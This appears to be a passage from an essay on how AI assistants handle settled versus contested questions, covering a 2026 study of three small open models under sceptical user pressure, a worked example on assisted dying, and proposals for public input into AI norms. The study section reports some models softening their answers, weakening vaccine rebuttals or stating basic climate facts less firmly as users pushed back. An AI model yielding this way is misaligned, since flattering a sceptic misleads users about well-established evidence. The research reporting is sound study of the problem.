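A correct classification is of little use if the assistant abandons it when a user objects. One fear is that a model will flatter a sceptic by presenting established science as one opinion among several. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested this on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), collecting 135,000 replies to single messages. The messages asked about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution in a neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical tone.

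None of the models resorted to false balance on climate change, the main test. Llama asserted the consensus more firmly to strong sceptics, using phrases that do so almost three times as often. Qwen's use of them rose less, and its tone softened. Mistral hardly changed. Because counting phrases is a crude measure, Cheon also had a judging model compare Llama's replies in pairs. It rated the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, a modest majority.

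There were two worrying exceptions. Llama's rebuttals became slightly weaker when a sceptical user repeated myths about vaccines, though they had become stronger for climate myths. Over five rounds of growing scepticism about the climate, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. Qwen's answers weakened the most overall.

Cheon also used a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was perfectly accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral. Mistral may have held its position partly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, which would explain why its behaviour changed once the pressure built up. These are small, older models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They suggest that developers should test long conversations and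 several subjects before relying on a model to hold its position.

### Assisted dying from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether assisted dying should be legal. The developer first has to separate the parts of the question. Some facts are settled, such as what the law allows in a particular place. Oregon has let terminally ill adults take prescribed lethal drugs since 1997. Other factual questions are still open, including how often legalisation creates pressure to die and how well safeguards detect that pressure. The rest is a dispute about values, both over how to weigh choice against protection and over whether intentionally ending a life is wrong even at the person's request.

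Survey results depend on the wording. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans would let doctors end a terminally ill patient's life "by some painless means", but only 51% would let doctors help the patient "commit suicide". A large minority disagreed in both cases. The gap isn't purely an effect of wording, because the two questions describe somewhat different acts.

Experts are divided too. When the British Medical Association asked its members in 2020 about a law that would let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to eligible patients, 40% wanted the association to support such a law, 33% to oppose it and 21% to stay neutral. Palliative care doctors leaned towards opposition. They know most about dying patients, but they may also see more of what good care can achieve.

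The developer would check whether its own raters give the same answer weeks later and under both of Gallup's wordings. Evidence on reflection already exists from France, where 184 randomly chosen citizens spent nine weekends in 2022 and 2023 studying the end of life and questioning experts. About three quarters of them favoured some form of assisted dying, and a quarter still did not. The vote doesn't show that the minority's reasons were sound, but people can accept the main arguments on either side without any factual error, and neither side has shown that the other's reasoning is faulty.

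The developer might reasonably put the probability that the question is settled at 5%. That is below both the 80% and the 20% thresholds, so people who disagree about how harmful each of the two errors is can still agree to present several views.

A good answer about assisted dying would state the law without hedging and describe the evidence on pressure and safeguards, including its uncertainties. It would explain the arguments from personal choice and relief of suffering, the fear for disabled and elderly people, and the belief that doctors should never intentionally end a life. It should also include compromises, such as a law limited to people with a few months to live, because many people support them. By default, it would not recommend a side. If the user seems to be asking about her own death, the assistant should address her situation and help her get support before explaining any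 debate.

Some questions within the topic are settled. Nobody can defend ending the life of a competent patient who has said she wants to live, and an assistant asked about that should simply say it is wrong.

New evidence could change parts of this classification. If long experience in many countries showed that pressure was rare and that safeguards caught it, the answer should report that as a fact, and people who oppose legalisation only because of that risk might change their minds. The question as a whole would remain contested, because others object to intentional killing itself. It would become settled only if one side's remaining arguments turned out to contain a mistake that informed people could recognise whatever their starting point, as happened with the defence of slavery. A new law or a larger majority in the polls would be a reason to review the classification, but not enough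 to change it.

### Who decides, and how to correct mistakes

Companies currently choose the norms for AI systems, mostly in private. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare two alternatives: leaving the choice to experts or to the people affected. They point out that training on human ratings builds norms into a model but doesn't make the choice of norms democratic, because someone still has to decide whose judgements to collect.

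One argument for letting the public decide an assistant's norms is that large groups are more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum find this weak because it assumes independent and competent voters, and because experts could vote too. They see more promise in the argument that imposing contested norms on people may be a kind of illegitimate coercion. If nobody can prove which norms are correct, giving the people affected a say might justify the result in another way. But they note that this argument depends on whether an assistant's norms can coerce its users, which is doubtful when users can ignore the answer. They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and favour combining them, with safeguards against any one body controlling AI.

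A natural way to classify questions is to have specialists judge the factual parts and an informed panel of ordinary people judge whether the value part is contested. The panel should include people from every side, and specialists could add arguments it had missed. Neither group should be able to declare a question settled merely by outvoting a minority. It would have to publish an explanation of the minority's error, so that the minority could reply.

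Mistakes are easier to correct if outsiders can see them. A developer could publish a list of the questions it treats as settled, with its reasons for each, the date of the decision and the evidence that would reopen the question. Users and researchers could then appeal to a body that is financially independent of the developer, and the developer would have to respond within a fixed time.

False consensus needs particular attention because it can make contrary evidence harder to find. If an assistant tells millions of people that a question is closed, fewer of them will encounter the other view, and later surveys and ratings may seem to confirm that the question is closed. The developer should therefore repeat its measurements regularly, include people who rarely use assistants, and compare the results with opinions recorded before the assistant became popular. When it changes a classification,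 it should announce the change, because people who asked earlier will otherwise keep relying on the old answer.
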